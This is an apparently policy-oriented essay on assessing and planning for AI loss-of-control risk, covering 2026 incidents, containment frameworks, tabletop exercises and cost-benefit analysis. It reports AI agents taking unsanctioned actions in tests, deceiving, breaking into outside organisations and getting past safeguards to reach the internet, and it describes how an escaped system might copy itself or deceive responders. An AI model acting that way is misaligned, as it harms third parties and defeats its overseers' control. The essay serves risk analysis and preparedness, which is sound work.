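The figure of 10 runs in 122, or 8%, is an average across seven models, and all of the unsanctioned actions came from two of them, Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the institute had divided the runs equally among the models, those two would have taken unsanctioned actions in about 10 of 35 runs, or 29%. The conditions were deliberately permissive, so neither percentage applies to the products that the public uses.

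OpenAI had another incident in September. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that an internal model got past security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. According to the Press Trust of India, the agent did this during a training run and used the access to query an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and paused most training and evaluation of its most capable models. This case did the least visible damage, but in one way it is more relevant to loss of control than the British tests, because OpenAI had tried to keep the agent off the internet, while the British institute had given its agents access.

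The November cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions is a different kind of evidence. Burnham told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools, but WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that the authorities did not yet know who was responsible. If people directed the attack, it is evidence of the threat from criminals or hostile states, not of AI escaping human control. The same is true of Burnham's statement that November saw more AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined.

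### Why the cases are not independent

These incidents have too much in common to count as separate warnings. The July cases all arose when people told AI agents to attack something. Mythos 5 appears in both Anthropic's disclosure and the British tests. Several of the year's cases also came from one testing contractor, so a single mistake in setting up tests could explain more than one of them.

The British count has the same problem on a smaller scale. The institute listed 19 unsanctioned actions, but The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the institute warned against reading them as 19 independent breaches. Most belonged to a few connected chains of behaviour, and one agent was behind most of those. Business Standard adds that an agent left account credentials in public, and other agents found and used them in later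 runs, so one run could affect another.

Other facts suggest that the list is too short. Outsiders learn about an incident inside a company when the company discloses it or a victim complains. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do, and that nobody can contain what they cannot detect. An agent that caused no visible trouble might never be counted. The known cases therefore show that such behaviour is possible and has happened under several sets of conditions, but not how common it is.

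### Rogue agents or careless companies

Some people think the phrase "rogue agent" understates companies' responsibility. They argue that a company that trains a model to break into computers, removes its safeguards and connects it to the internet should expect it to break into one. Country News' *OpenAI Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* took the British report as evidence that an industry marketing the same agents as the future of business had lax safeguards around testing.

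The details support much of this criticism. Anthropic had misconfigured its tests. Pinsent Masons notes that the British institute identified five factors that may have contributed to its own incident. Besides the missing safeguards and open internet access, the institute had never told the agents what they must not do online. According to The Decoder, the institute sees the deception as a by-product of the agents pursuing their assigned task. The agents may also have mistaken their targets for part of the exercise. Willison quotes the institute describing the targets as "what were, in practice, real people and organisations", which leaves this possibility open.

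But an incident caused by carelessness can still be a loss of control, just as a rail crash caused by poor maintenance is still a crash. A public institute that studies AI risks made the same kind of errors as the companies, which suggests that such errors are common and that governments should expect more of these incidents. The carelessness matters more for deciding what to do, because stricter rules for tests might prevent many such cases with little effort but would do less about a model that misbehaved in ordinary use. The charge of carelessness applies less to the September incident, because OpenAI had put a barrier in place, although a critic could reply that the barrier should have been better.

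The agents' apparently mild aims are not very comforting either. An agent that attacks a company just to find out how a test is scored can harm people as much as one that means to hurt them.

### How far this is from strict loss of control

All of these incidents were deviations. The operator could end the test, and when it did, the agents stopped. A strict loss of control would require a good deal more:

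| What would have to happen | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An agent acts against its operator's wishes | Seen repeatedly, mostly in cyber tests |
| Nobody who could stop it notices in time | Seen for periods of hours or days |
| It keeps running after its operator tries to stop it | Not seen in any of these incidents |
| It survives while companies and governments search for it | Nobody has measured this, and a realistic test would be dangerous |
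| It gains the means to do permanent, worldwide harm | Tests measure some of the relevant knowledge, but not whether a system could act on it alone |
| Every attempt to regain control fails | Unknown |

Researchers have measured some of the capabilities an AI would need for the early steps, and the clearest trend is in cyberattacks. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute found that models succeeded at apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from less than 10% two years earlier, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. One model had completed a task that would normally need an expert with up to ten years' experience. The length of the cyber tasks models could finish without direction was doubling about every eight months. The long, improvised attacks of July 2026 suggest that this progress continued.

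There is less evidence on autonomy, but it has changed quickly. In the same report, the institute said it had seen early signs of relevant capabilities only in tightly controlled experiments, and that none of the models it tested had behaved harmfully of its own accord. Seven months later, it disclosed an incident of its own. According to The Decoder, the institute said that risks from AI autonomy and deception had never before appeared so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Part of the difference may come from the test conditions, since an agent without internet access cannot affect people outside the test. Even so, an official still relying on the December finding in August would have had outdated information.

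Some measurements are encouraging. The institute's testers needed several hours to find a general way around the safety rules of newer models, compared with minutes for older ones. But those rules are mainly meant to stop people from misusing a model, and would help less if the model itself caused the harm. The testers also found some weakness in every system they examined.

There is almost no direct evidence for the later steps in the table, and the size of the risk depends heavily on them. The chance of strict loss of control by way of a bounded case is the chance of a bounded case multiplied by the share of such cases that become permanent. Suppose, for illustration, that a bounded case has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year and that 1 in 50 would become permanent. The yearly chance of strict loss of control by this route is then 1 in 10,000. If 1 in 5 would become permanent, it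 is 1 in 1,000. The incidents of 2026 are evidence about the chance of a bounded case, but they provide very little evidence about the share that would become permanent.

Sceptics sometimes extend this reasoning by listing many steps, giving each a modest probability and multiplying them to get a tiny number. That works only if success at one step doesn't make the next more likely, and here it probably does. A system good enough at attacking computers to survive a shutdown would probably also be better than today's systems at obtaining money and hiding from a search. But a bounded case that shut down data centres for a week would lead governments to spend far more on finding and stopping the system than anyone spends now, which could make the later steps harder.

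### What the companies stand to gain

Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell AI, which have reasons both to exaggerate the risk and to conceal it. Warning that a product may become too powerful to control also advertises its power. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* quotes a letter in which Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, acknowledged claims that the warnings were "marketing hype" before a stock-market flotation. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the American government to have the power to halt the development of dangerous models. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* notes that this was two weeks after his company's record-breaking stock-market debut.

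Regulation could also protect large companies from smaller rivals. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture" in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He argues that big laboratories can afford the fixed costs of audits and risk assessments, while businesses with small custom models can't.

These motives are a good reason to discount a company's forecasts, but a weaker reason to doubt its admissions. Anthropic did not obviously gain by telling customers that its models had broken into three organisations. Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt, but Hugging Face disclosed the breach of its systems four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. A stunt would also be an odd explanation for the British tests, since the institute has no model to sell. The institute does depend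 on the companies for access to their models and for many of the figures in its November letter, so it is more disinterested than they are but not fully independent.

Actions that cost money are more persuasive than essays. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei called this a very substantial delay when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI said that its September pause had hurt it competitively. Outsiders cannot check how much either company lost. If Anthropic's next model would have been late anyway, the company lost little by postponing the training. The decisions suggest that some people inside the companies take the danger seriously, but they don't show that those people have estimated it correctly.

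### What an official could put on record

The British scoring method lets assessors state how confident they are, which is useful when the evidence is this uneven. An official could give deviations the highest likelihood score with high confidence, since several occurred in 2026 alone. The impact score would depend on the scenario the official chose. The known cases did limited damage, but an agent that accidentally got into a hospital network might do much more.

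There is only weak evidence for the risk of a bounded loss of control. AI agents have shown some of the necessary behaviour, including deception, cooperation with other agents and attacks on outside systems, but none is known to have kept running after its operator tried to shut it down. Likelihood scores of 2, 3 or 4 would all be defensible, and together they cover probabilities from 0.2% to 25% over five years. An official could not justify a much narrower range, or a claim that the scenario is too fanciful to assess.

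An honest entry for strict loss of control would leave the likelihood blank and explain why. Experts have described ways it could happen, but no measurement rules these out or shows how likely they are. A score would give false precision to a disagreement about future technology.

The official could also record which missing facts would be easiest to get. Nobody outside the companies knows how many agents have deviated in ordinary internal use, how long each case lasted before anyone noticed, or whether any agent resisted a shutdown. The companies could count these cases now, and a government could ask for the figures without waiting for experts to agree about the risk of extinction.

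## Whether officials could do anything useful in advance

A high likelihood score would not by itself justify a plan, because officials also have to judge actionability, or how much acting in advance would reduce the harm. A government can't stop a volcano from erupting, but it can move people out of the way, so a plan is worth having. If a nearby star were about to explode, no plan would help, however certain the explosion was. Defenders of the low priority can argue that a serious loss of control would be more like the exploding star than the volcano.

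### Plans that only reassure

Organisations sometimes write plans for things they cannot do. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke calls these plans "fantasy documents". In his examples, the US Post Office planned how to deliver mail after a nuclear war, oil companies promised to collect 10 million gallons of oil spilled at sea, and regulators tried to convince people that everyone could leave crowded Long Island after a catastrophic accident at a nuclear power plant there. None of the planners had experienced such a disaster, so they described the past in ways that made them seem qualified. Clarke concludes that the plans had no chance of working but served as symbols of control.

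Grist (2010) interviewed Clarke after a BP oil well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico, and reported that he thinks most corporate contingency plans are fantasy documents. Reporters found that BP's long spill plan for the Gulf listed walruses among the local wildlife, and that one of the experts it named was a professor who had died several years earlier.

A plan for AI could easily turn out the same way. Suppose a ministry wrote that officials would "work with developers to isolate the affected system and restore services". That might satisfy a parliamentary committee, but officials would still not know whom to ring. Companies could also cite the plan as evidence that their riskiest work was safe, and if the plan made people less careful, it would be worse than having none.

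This argument is much weaker against modest plans. Anyone can test a promise that a duty officer will answer the phone at three in the morning, which was not true of the promise to deliver mail after a nuclear war. Clarke's own remedy is for organisations to admit what they cannot control, but they may have to try planning to find out what that is. In 1983 Suffolk County, where the Long Island plant stood, concluded that nobody could evacuate the area safely and refused to take part in an evacuation plan. The dispute helped to close the plant in 1989, before it had operated commercially. By trying to plan, the county had learned that it would have to rely on prevention.

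Planning could also fail because the AI system is more capable than the people opposing it. Unlike a flood, such a system might anticipate the response and act first. It might copy itself elsewhere before anyone disconnected it, or deceive the officials trying to find it.

RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* describes a study in which 24 specialists in the United States judged 11 kinds of legal and policy measure in early 2025. They had limited optimism about most of the measures and grew more sceptical over three rounds. But they were judging how feasible and desirable the measures were, and a measure that Congress is unlikely to pass could still work if passed.

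### From detection to containment

The RAND study by Somani and colleagues divides the work into detection, escalation and containment. Detection currently depends on developers' own tests before release and their own monitoring afterwards, with few independent checks. A model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Openly released models are even harder to monitor, because anyone can modify and run them without oversight. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments track large computing resources, consider compulsory incident reporting, and give employees of AI companies a protected way to report concerns. This protected channel would have helped the worried employees in Wasil and colleagues' scenario, who did not know which official to contact.

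Researchers found that companies' safety frameworks differ on how to decide when a problem should go to someone more senior. They want developers to write clear procedures for this and practise them regularly. Governments could borrow a scale of seriousness from other disasters. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe as one that could be expected to kill at least dozens of people or do billions of dollars of damage, which matches the top tier of China's plan for natural disasters. Such a scale would help officials agree on how bad an event was, but a response meant to prevent a catastrophe has to begin before dozens of people die.

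The advice on containment is the least developed. Somani and colleagues say that firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough, and that containing a serious incident will require advances in technical safety research. Governments cannot plan to use methods that have not been invented, so the defenders of low priority have a reasonable argument here. Their argument is weaker for reporting rules and employee hotlines, which need no new science.

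Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) focuses on what happens after detection. He separates cases where regaining control is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible. Only the costly cases need a response plan. For the impossible ones, he recommends strengthening infrastructure and institutions beforehand so that people would still have some way to regain control.

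His response has two stages. In the first, containment, the authorities cut the system off from the computers, networks, power or machinery it depends on. In the second, which he calls threat neutralisation, they make sure it has gone before they turn everything back on. If they restored services too early, a surviving copy could start the emergency again. Hospitals and banks could therefore have to manage without their computers until the second stage is complete.

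Gruetzemacher wants different kinds of containment for different causes of loss of control. If many AI systems interact too fast for people to follow, and nobody intends harm, automatic circuit breakers could separate them, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall sharply. If a system is resisting control, he prefers a series of increasingly severe steps, each of which needs approval from a higher authority. The mildest steps affect one system or building. The most severe would shut down power and other essential infrastructure over wide areas and could kill many people.

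He suggests that authorities use each level of containment when the damage from the incident roughly equals the damage the containment would do. This rule could make them wait too long. A shutdown cannot undo past damage, so they should compare its cost with the future damage it would prevent. If a system is still spreading, waiting until it has done £10 billion of damage before accepting a £10 billion shutdown could make an even larger shutdown necessary.

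His account of timing is more useful. He describes a short period in which a capable system has escaped but still depends on computers that people can identify. Suppose the number of copies doubles every six hours, starting from one. Officials who respond after 12 hours would have four copies to find, while those who respond after three days would have 4,096. If officials would otherwise spend most of those three days arguing over who was in charge, even a one-page plan would make a large difference. But if the copies doubled every ten minutes, both responses would come too late, and only automatic measures could help. So the value of a plan depends partly on how fast the system would spread, which nobody knows.

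Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his framework leaves out detection, verification and international coordination. He also doesn't explain how officials would tell an accidental case from an adversarial one during the emergency, although his choice of response depends on that distinction.

### When the system has already spread

RAND has also studied what a government could do if it missed that early period. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered a hostile AI system that had spread, or was about to spread, around the world and was an imminent threat to human well-being and the American government. He examined three things that the United States might be able to do alone and at short notice:

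| Option | Intended effect | Main cost | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space that produce electromagnetic pulses | Destroy the electronics the system runs on | Damage to power and communications that people also need; other countries could mistake it for a nuclear attack | Buildings shield equipment; covering a tenth of the world's land might take about 150 explosions |
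| A global internet shutdown | Stop the system from spreading and coordinating its copies | Severe disruption to finance, public safety and industry | The internet has over 1,000 exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables and many private links, and a capable system might find its own routes |
| Specialised AI programs | Take computing power away from the system, or find and delete it | The programs could themselves get out of control | The idea is speculative, and a sophisticated system might defeat them |

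Vermeer concluded that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against a system that has spread this far. Shutting down the internet would at best contain the system, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

For this extreme case, the defenders are largely right that a detailed response plan would be of little use. But Vermeer also thinks that countries need to coordinate and plan before a crisis, because sudden action by one country would be risky and probably insufficient. And he thinks the lack of good countermeasures makes prevention extremely important. Someone who gives planning a low priority because a response would be hopeless should therefore want a higher priority for prevention.

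Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre. He writes that such measures would probably be better than a pulse attack where the authorities can identify specific targets. His pessimism therefore does not apply if responders catch the system while it is still in a few known places.

Some researchers think defenders could still defeat a very capable system. Gruetzemacher argues that they do not have to outsmart it if they can rely on physical and mathematical limits it cannot get around. For example, a program cannot turn a valve that only moves by hand, although it might persuade or trick a person into turning it. A forum post, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, adds that defences that could stop a superintelligent system would also protect against a criminal or hostile state that controlled one. Building such defences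 would be an enormous task, and Gruetzemacher says it is unclear which organisation could manage it.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

The best available evidence of what officials would lack in an emergency comes from a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, held with different participants over two months beginning in spring 2025. In each run, which lasted about two hours, 11 to 14 people played members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior group that advises the American president in a crisis. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations.

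In the first half, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew what they wanted.

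The players' decisions in the first half depended mostly on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they would regard the attack as an act of war and want to deter or pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they might want China in an international coalition. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought they would need China's help quickly to lock down networks. The government could not easily prepare to fight China and work closely with it at the same time, so a mistake about the cause could have ruined the response.

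The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of essential services and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

They found many gaps in what the government could do:

- They did not know which machines and infrastructure were most vulnerable, or how to switch off only those.
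- They lacked a fast way to analyse an unfamiliar AI system and trace its origin, and thought that much of the necessary expertise was in private companies.
- They wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care.
- They wanted a private channel to China for discussing a rogue AI, set up before any crisis.
- They had no ready-made plan for finding compromised systems, tracking them and shutting them down.

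Players in one run pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications, so the government would also need a secure way to talk to companies and allies. In two runs, players discussed what to ask of the public but did not reach agreement. Some thought that civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

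The exercise gives good evidence that experienced people who face this problem unprepared don't know what they can switch off or whom they can trust. It gives much weaker evidence that planning would solve the problem. The players could ask for new capabilities but did not get to use them, and many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. RAND also designed the scenario to be severe, so it was likely to expose shortages. Smith and colleagues say later groups may receive some of the missing capabilities. A better test would give a response plan to half the groups, chosen at random, and compare how quickly and how well the groups with and without a plan responded.

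European officials have tried similar exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a simulated AI crisis. Britain's AI Security Institute helped develop the exercises, so the British government already has some of the expertise it would need to run its own.

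### Planning by capability

An obvious weakness of the players' lists is that they come from a single story. Capability-based planning tries to avoid this by building response abilities that are useful across many scenarios, instead of writing a plan for each. In August 2026, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues applied the method to AI in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*.

Officials can plan for a scenario without knowing how likely it is. Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Officials can ask who would notice if this happened today, which agency would be responsible, and what legal power that agency would need to stop the model. They can answer these questions whether they think the chance is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000.

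The method has four main steps:

1. Write a varied set of scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues produced about 28, covering loss of control, extreme concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks.
2. List things that a government might need to do. They listed 65 capabilities, each of which combines an action with a target, such as cutting off an AI system that is already in use.
3. Rate every capability against every scenario. Raters decide whether the scenario calls for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score its effectiveness and harmful side effects from 1 to 3.
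4. Choose priorities according to a stated rule, such as preferring capabilities that help in many scenarios and do little damage.

The scenarios chosen in the first step need to vary, because a narrow set leads to a narrow list of capabilities. American planners once based a national list on 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism. To avoid a similar bias, Mengesha and colleagues chose scenarios that differed on predetermined factors. For loss of control, these were whether access to the AI was concentrated or widespread, whether the harm was tangible, and whether the AI had begun to improve itself.

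So far they have rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each once or twice, and they did the rating themselves. They describe the results as illustrative, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

Coordination came up most often. Getting government institutions working on the problem and acting jointly with other countries both ranked near the top under almost every rule. But coordination rarely decided the outcome. Getting institutions working met the test for a decisive effect in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing an AI system already in use. Naming a lead official, for example, would almost always help a government but would seldom be enough.

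Mengesha and colleagues also put the gap between what was needed and what a government could improvise at 62% for loss of control, compared with 36% for cyberattacks, which existing institutions can do more to handle. The larger gap for loss of control counts against the argument that generic emergency planning will be enough.

Another result supports the defenders' case. In the most demanding loss-of-control scenario, the raters considered 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable, so any one gap could make the response fail. A government with an independent 90% chance of getting each of those 12 right would have only a 28% chance of getting them all right. A cheap plan that covered half of them might achieve almost nothing. But this was the most demanding case, and a yes-or-no rating of "indispensable" probably exaggerates the problem, because a response that removed most copies of a system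 and kept the hospitals open would be better than one that did neither.

Britain could use the method without creating a new institution. It already runs a National Capabilities Assessment, which tested 23 response capabilities in 2026. But Mengesha and colleagues found that no body was named as responsible for working out which capabilities an AI crisis would require. They recommend starting with two simple tasks: naming a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis, and checking the government's existing contacts with AI companies, their suppliers and allied regulators.

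### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who doubt that anyone can put a useful probability on an AI catastrophe, reach a partly similar conclusion in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take time to adopt a new technology safely. They consider catastrophic loss of control speculative. They mainly recommend resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from shocks even if nobody has predicted them. They oppose policies that would restrict powerful AI to a few organisations, partly because a failure at one of them could then affect everyone.

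Resilience appeals to people who otherwise disagree. Jackson (2026) recommends it in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* as part of a strategy for competing with other countries in AI. Gruetzemacher supports it because he takes extreme loss of control seriously. He argues that officials will be more willing to order a necessary shutdown if they know that hospitals and food supplies can survive it.

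Resilience alone would not end the emergency, because somebody would still have to find and stop the AI system. The argument from slow adoption also covers only part of the danger, because an AI system can harm organizations that have not adopted it. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face from an internal test.

### Which preparations would help

The proposals combine ordinary emergency planning, preparation for any AI incident, and work specific to loss of control. The table gives a judgement of how much each would help. No preparation can reverse a strict loss of control, so the last column covers whether each could stop a bounded case from becoming strict.

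| Preparation | Deviation | Bounded loss of control | Stopping a bounded case from becoming strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Useful whatever the cause** | | | |
| Manual operation of utilities | Helps if an agent reaches a utility | Helps a lot, because services can continue during a shutdown | May help by keeping essential services in human hands |
| Backup communications | Rarely needed | Helps a lot if normal networks are unsafe | May help responders keep working |
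| **Useful for any AI incident** | | | |
| A duty officer with contacts at laboratories and data centres | Helps find the source sooner | Helps most in the first hours | May help if the system spreads slowly enough |
| Incident reporting | Helps people learn from small failures | May give earlier notice | May help for the same reason |
| Legal authority to order a shutdown | Seldom needed if the company cooperates | Important if an owner refuses or cannot act | May help while copies are in known places |
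| **Useful only for loss of control** | | | |
| Ways to find hidden copies and confirm that none remain | Little needed | Necessary, but still partly a research problem | Could be decisive if they work |
| An agreed channel with other governments about a rogue AI | Rarely needed | Important if copies run abroad | May help if governments act quickly |
| Global measures such as an internet shutdown | Would do far more harm than good | Would probably do more harm than good | Unreliable |

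The Hugging Face breach offers a rough test of how useful a duty officer would be. OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. An official with the right contacts could have asked every major laboratory on the first day to check its recent cyber tests, and might have found the source sooner. This would not have prevented the known damage, because the attack was already over, but it would have mattered much more if the agents had still been running.

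The defenders' objection that nobody can plan for an event nobody can describe does not apply to the measures in the first five rows. An official can keep a list of people who can disconnect a server without knowing how an AI system escaped. These measures would also help against criminals who used AI, so even someone who thinks loss of control very unlikely could support them. Their cost, and the danger that a government might abuse a shutdown power, are separate objections.

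The defenders can still reply that manual controls and backup communications belong to ordinary emergency planning, so they do not justify a higher priority for AI. That is fair, provided planners test them against an emergency in which the authorities deliberately switch off a data centre and may have to keep it off for weeks. The objection also remains strong against detailed plans for a system that has already spread around the world. The sensible step now is to fund research into finding hidden copies, since a written procedure would have to rely on methods that do not yet exist.

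The disagreement about response planning is therefore mostly about the middle three rows and a channel with other governments. Officials could prepare all of these without predicting exactly what an escaped system would do, but each could turn into a fantasy document if nobody practised using it. A government could test its contact list by ringing several cloud companies on a Sunday night and asking each to find and disconnect a harmless program that officials had already put on its servers.

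## What planning costs and what it displaces

Ringing cloud companies on a Sunday night would take a few days of officials' time. A permanent team able to trace an escaped AI system would cost millions of pounds a year, and its members could be doing other useful work. A defender of the low priority can accept that AI is dangerous and that planning would help, and still object that the same people would save more lives in other jobs.

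### The break-even calculation

A preparation is worth its cost if it prevents more harm, on average, than it costs. Suppose it costs *c* a year and would reduce the loss from an emergency, *L*, by a fraction *r*. If the emergency has a probability *p* of happening in any year, the preparation saves *p* × *r* × *L* a year on average. The break-even probability is the value of *p* at which this saving equals the cost:

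*p* = *c* / (*rL*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a preparation costs £20 million a year and would reduce a £100 billion loss by 5%. It would save £5 billion in an emergency, so it breaks even if the yearly probability of an emergency is 0.4%, or one every 250 years. A £200 million programme with the same effect would break even at 4%, or one every 25 years.

Over five years, those probabilities come to about 2% and 18%. The evidence on a bounded loss of control is compatible with anything from 0.2% to 25% over the same period. An official whose estimate is below 2% would reject both preparations, one whose estimate is above 18% would accept both, and one whose estimate is in between would accept only the cheaper one.

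The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions. These are the yearly break-even probabilities for the £20 million preparation:

| Share of the loss prevented | Loss of £10 billion | Loss of £100 billion | Loss of £1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 40% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 4% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.04% | 0.004% |

A tenfold error in either the assumed loss or the share of it that a plan would prevent changes the result tenfold. The share is harder to defend. Officials can compare the loss with the cost of past pandemics or banking crises, but nobody has measured how much a plan would reduce the harm from an escaped AI system, and the true figure could be zero. The share also probably shrinks as an emergency becomes more severe and the loss grows.

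### A test on counterterrorism

In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) applied this method to the United States, where domestic counterterrorism spending rose by about $75 billion a year after the September 11 attacks. They generously assumed that the extra money had halved the risk of attacks, then calculated how many attacks there would have to be for the spending to break even.

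To justify the increase, the country would have had to suffer, without any security measures, about 300 attacks a year on the scale of the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which they estimated cost $500 million. Thirty attacks a year like the 2005 London bombings, or three like September 11 every four years, would also have justified it. In the 12 years after September 11, they counted 54 cases of Islamist terrorists planning or committing violence in the United States, with 19 deaths. They concluded that the increase had probably been too large.

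The same method gave a more favorable result for the FBI, whose counterterrorism work cost about $3 billion a year. Assuming that work reduced the risk by 90%, it would break even if an attack like September 11 would otherwise happen once every 60 years. Mueller and Stewart left readers to decide whether that was plausible.

Their case against the overall increase is persuasive because they made assumptions that favoured the spending and still found it unjustified. But it depends on a long record of plots, and there is no such record for a bounded loss of control. For AI, officials can use the calculation only to work out what they would have to believe to justify a decision. Under the assumptions above, a minister who refuses to fund the £20 million preparation must think the yearly chance of the emergency is below 1 in 250, or have a better use for the money.

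### The next pound

Suppose the minister puts the chance at 1% a year. The preparation then saves £50 million a year on average, or £2.50 for each pound spent. That is well above its cost, but if the same staff could save £6 for each pound by improving flood warnings, the minister should have them do that first.

AI planning may have to compete for money with spending that has very high returns. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, estimated that the average dollar the American government spent on preparing for natural disasters prevented about $15 of future damage. The £20 million AI preparation would match that return only if the probability of an emergency were 6% a year, 15 times the break-even level. The comparison is rough because an average over past spending doesn't show what the next dollar would achieve.

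Security spending can also do badly by this standard. In a separate assessment, Stewart and Mueller estimated that the increase in federal homeland security spending cost $64 million to $600 million per life saved. American safety regulation usually aimed for $1 million to $10 million. Even if security spending cost only $64 million per life saved and ordinary safety measures cost $10 million, moving the money to those measures would have saved about six times as many lives.

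The first measures a government takes are usually the best value. Mueller and Stewart cite a study of shopping centres in which a cheap scheme for reporting suspicious packages reduced the risk by 60%, while costly bag searches at the entrances reduced it by only 15%. An AI programme might follow the same pattern. If the first £20 million a year prevented 5% of the £100 billion loss and another £180 million prevented a further 5%, the whole £200 million programme would break even at a 2% annual chance of the loss, but the extra £180 million would break even only at 3.6%. If the true chance were 3%, the whole programme would look worthwhile, but the government would do better to buy only the first part.

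It also matters whether staff can move to other work. Mueller and Stewart prefer FBI investigators to airport body scanners partly because investigators can deal with any terrorist threat and change targets quickly. By the same reasoning, investigators who can trace a hostile AI agent are a better use of money if they can also trace human criminals when no such agent is loose.

Governments may be shorter of experts than of money. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a congressional hearing in July 2026 that experts in testing AI models were hard to recruit because they could easily earn more in the private sector. If the same few experts would test new models, investigate incidents and write the response plan, the plan would displace other AI safety work and have little effect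 on flood defence. Critics of giving planning a low priority should take this trade-off seriously, because they usually want more testing too.

The work that planning displaces may also be more urgent. After September 11, American officials delayed a hurricane exercise for New Orleans, and the city flooded in 2005.

### The other unlikely catastrophes

A small chance of a vast loss is a reason to plan for many things besides AI. An enormous solar storm could damage power grids across several continents. A supervolcano or an asteroid could cool the climate and ruin harvests. It is easy to think of more examples. A government that spent £20 million a year on each of 50 such scenarios would spend £1 billion a year, mostly on things that will not happen in anyone's lifetime.

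Mueller's *Assessing Measures Designed to Protect the Homeland* found the same difficulty in protecting buildings from terrorists. The number of possible targets is practically unlimited, and the chance of an attack on any particular one is close to zero. Terrorists can also switch from a protected target to an unprotected one, so he thought protection made sense in only a few cases. Switching is a problem with AI too, because strengthening one company's network achieves little if an agent can move to another.

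The objection defeats any case for AI planning that assumes every conceivable catastrophe deserves a plan. But a government doesn't have to treat all 50 scenarios alike. It can estimate *p* × *r* × *L* for each one, divide by the cost of planning, and plan first for the scenarios that score highest. Supervolcanoes are easier to assess in one respect, because geologists can date past eruptions and estimate how often they happen. But the yearly chance of an eruption is about what it was in 1900, while the danger from AI is changing. AI agents broke into outside organisations several times in 2026, and their abilities are growing. A government could also settle several basic questions about AI, such as who may order a shutdown, at almost no cost.

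Some preparations, such as backup communications, help in more than one scenario, so planners should compare their cost with the total savings across those scenarios. The total may justify the purchase even if no single scenario would. When planners rank measures that are useful only against a runaway AI, they can count only the savings from that scenario.

### When the possible loss is enormous

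In 2004, Richard Posner argued that the September 11 attacks were very hard to prevent. His book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, published the same year, argued that societies do far too little about unlikely disasters that could kill most or all of humanity. People find very small probabilities hard to grasp, politicians serve short terms, and most of the benefit of prevention goes to other countries and later generations. Posner wanted governments to apply cost-benefit analysis to these disasters anyway. He put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, a deliberately low figure. At that figure, even a 1 in 10 million yearly chance that a particle accelerator would destroy the Earth has an expected cost of $60 million a year, which is large enough for Congress to consider.

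The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reached a similar but more cautious conclusion in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). He argued that a catastrophe can do harm beyond the deaths it causes, because it may destroy a society's ability to recover. Governments should therefore be willing to pay somewhat more than the expected loss to prevent one, as people do when they buy insurance. He thought it could be sensible to guard against the worst outcome when nobody can assign probabilities at all, as long as the precaution does not cost too much or create comparable dangers of its own.

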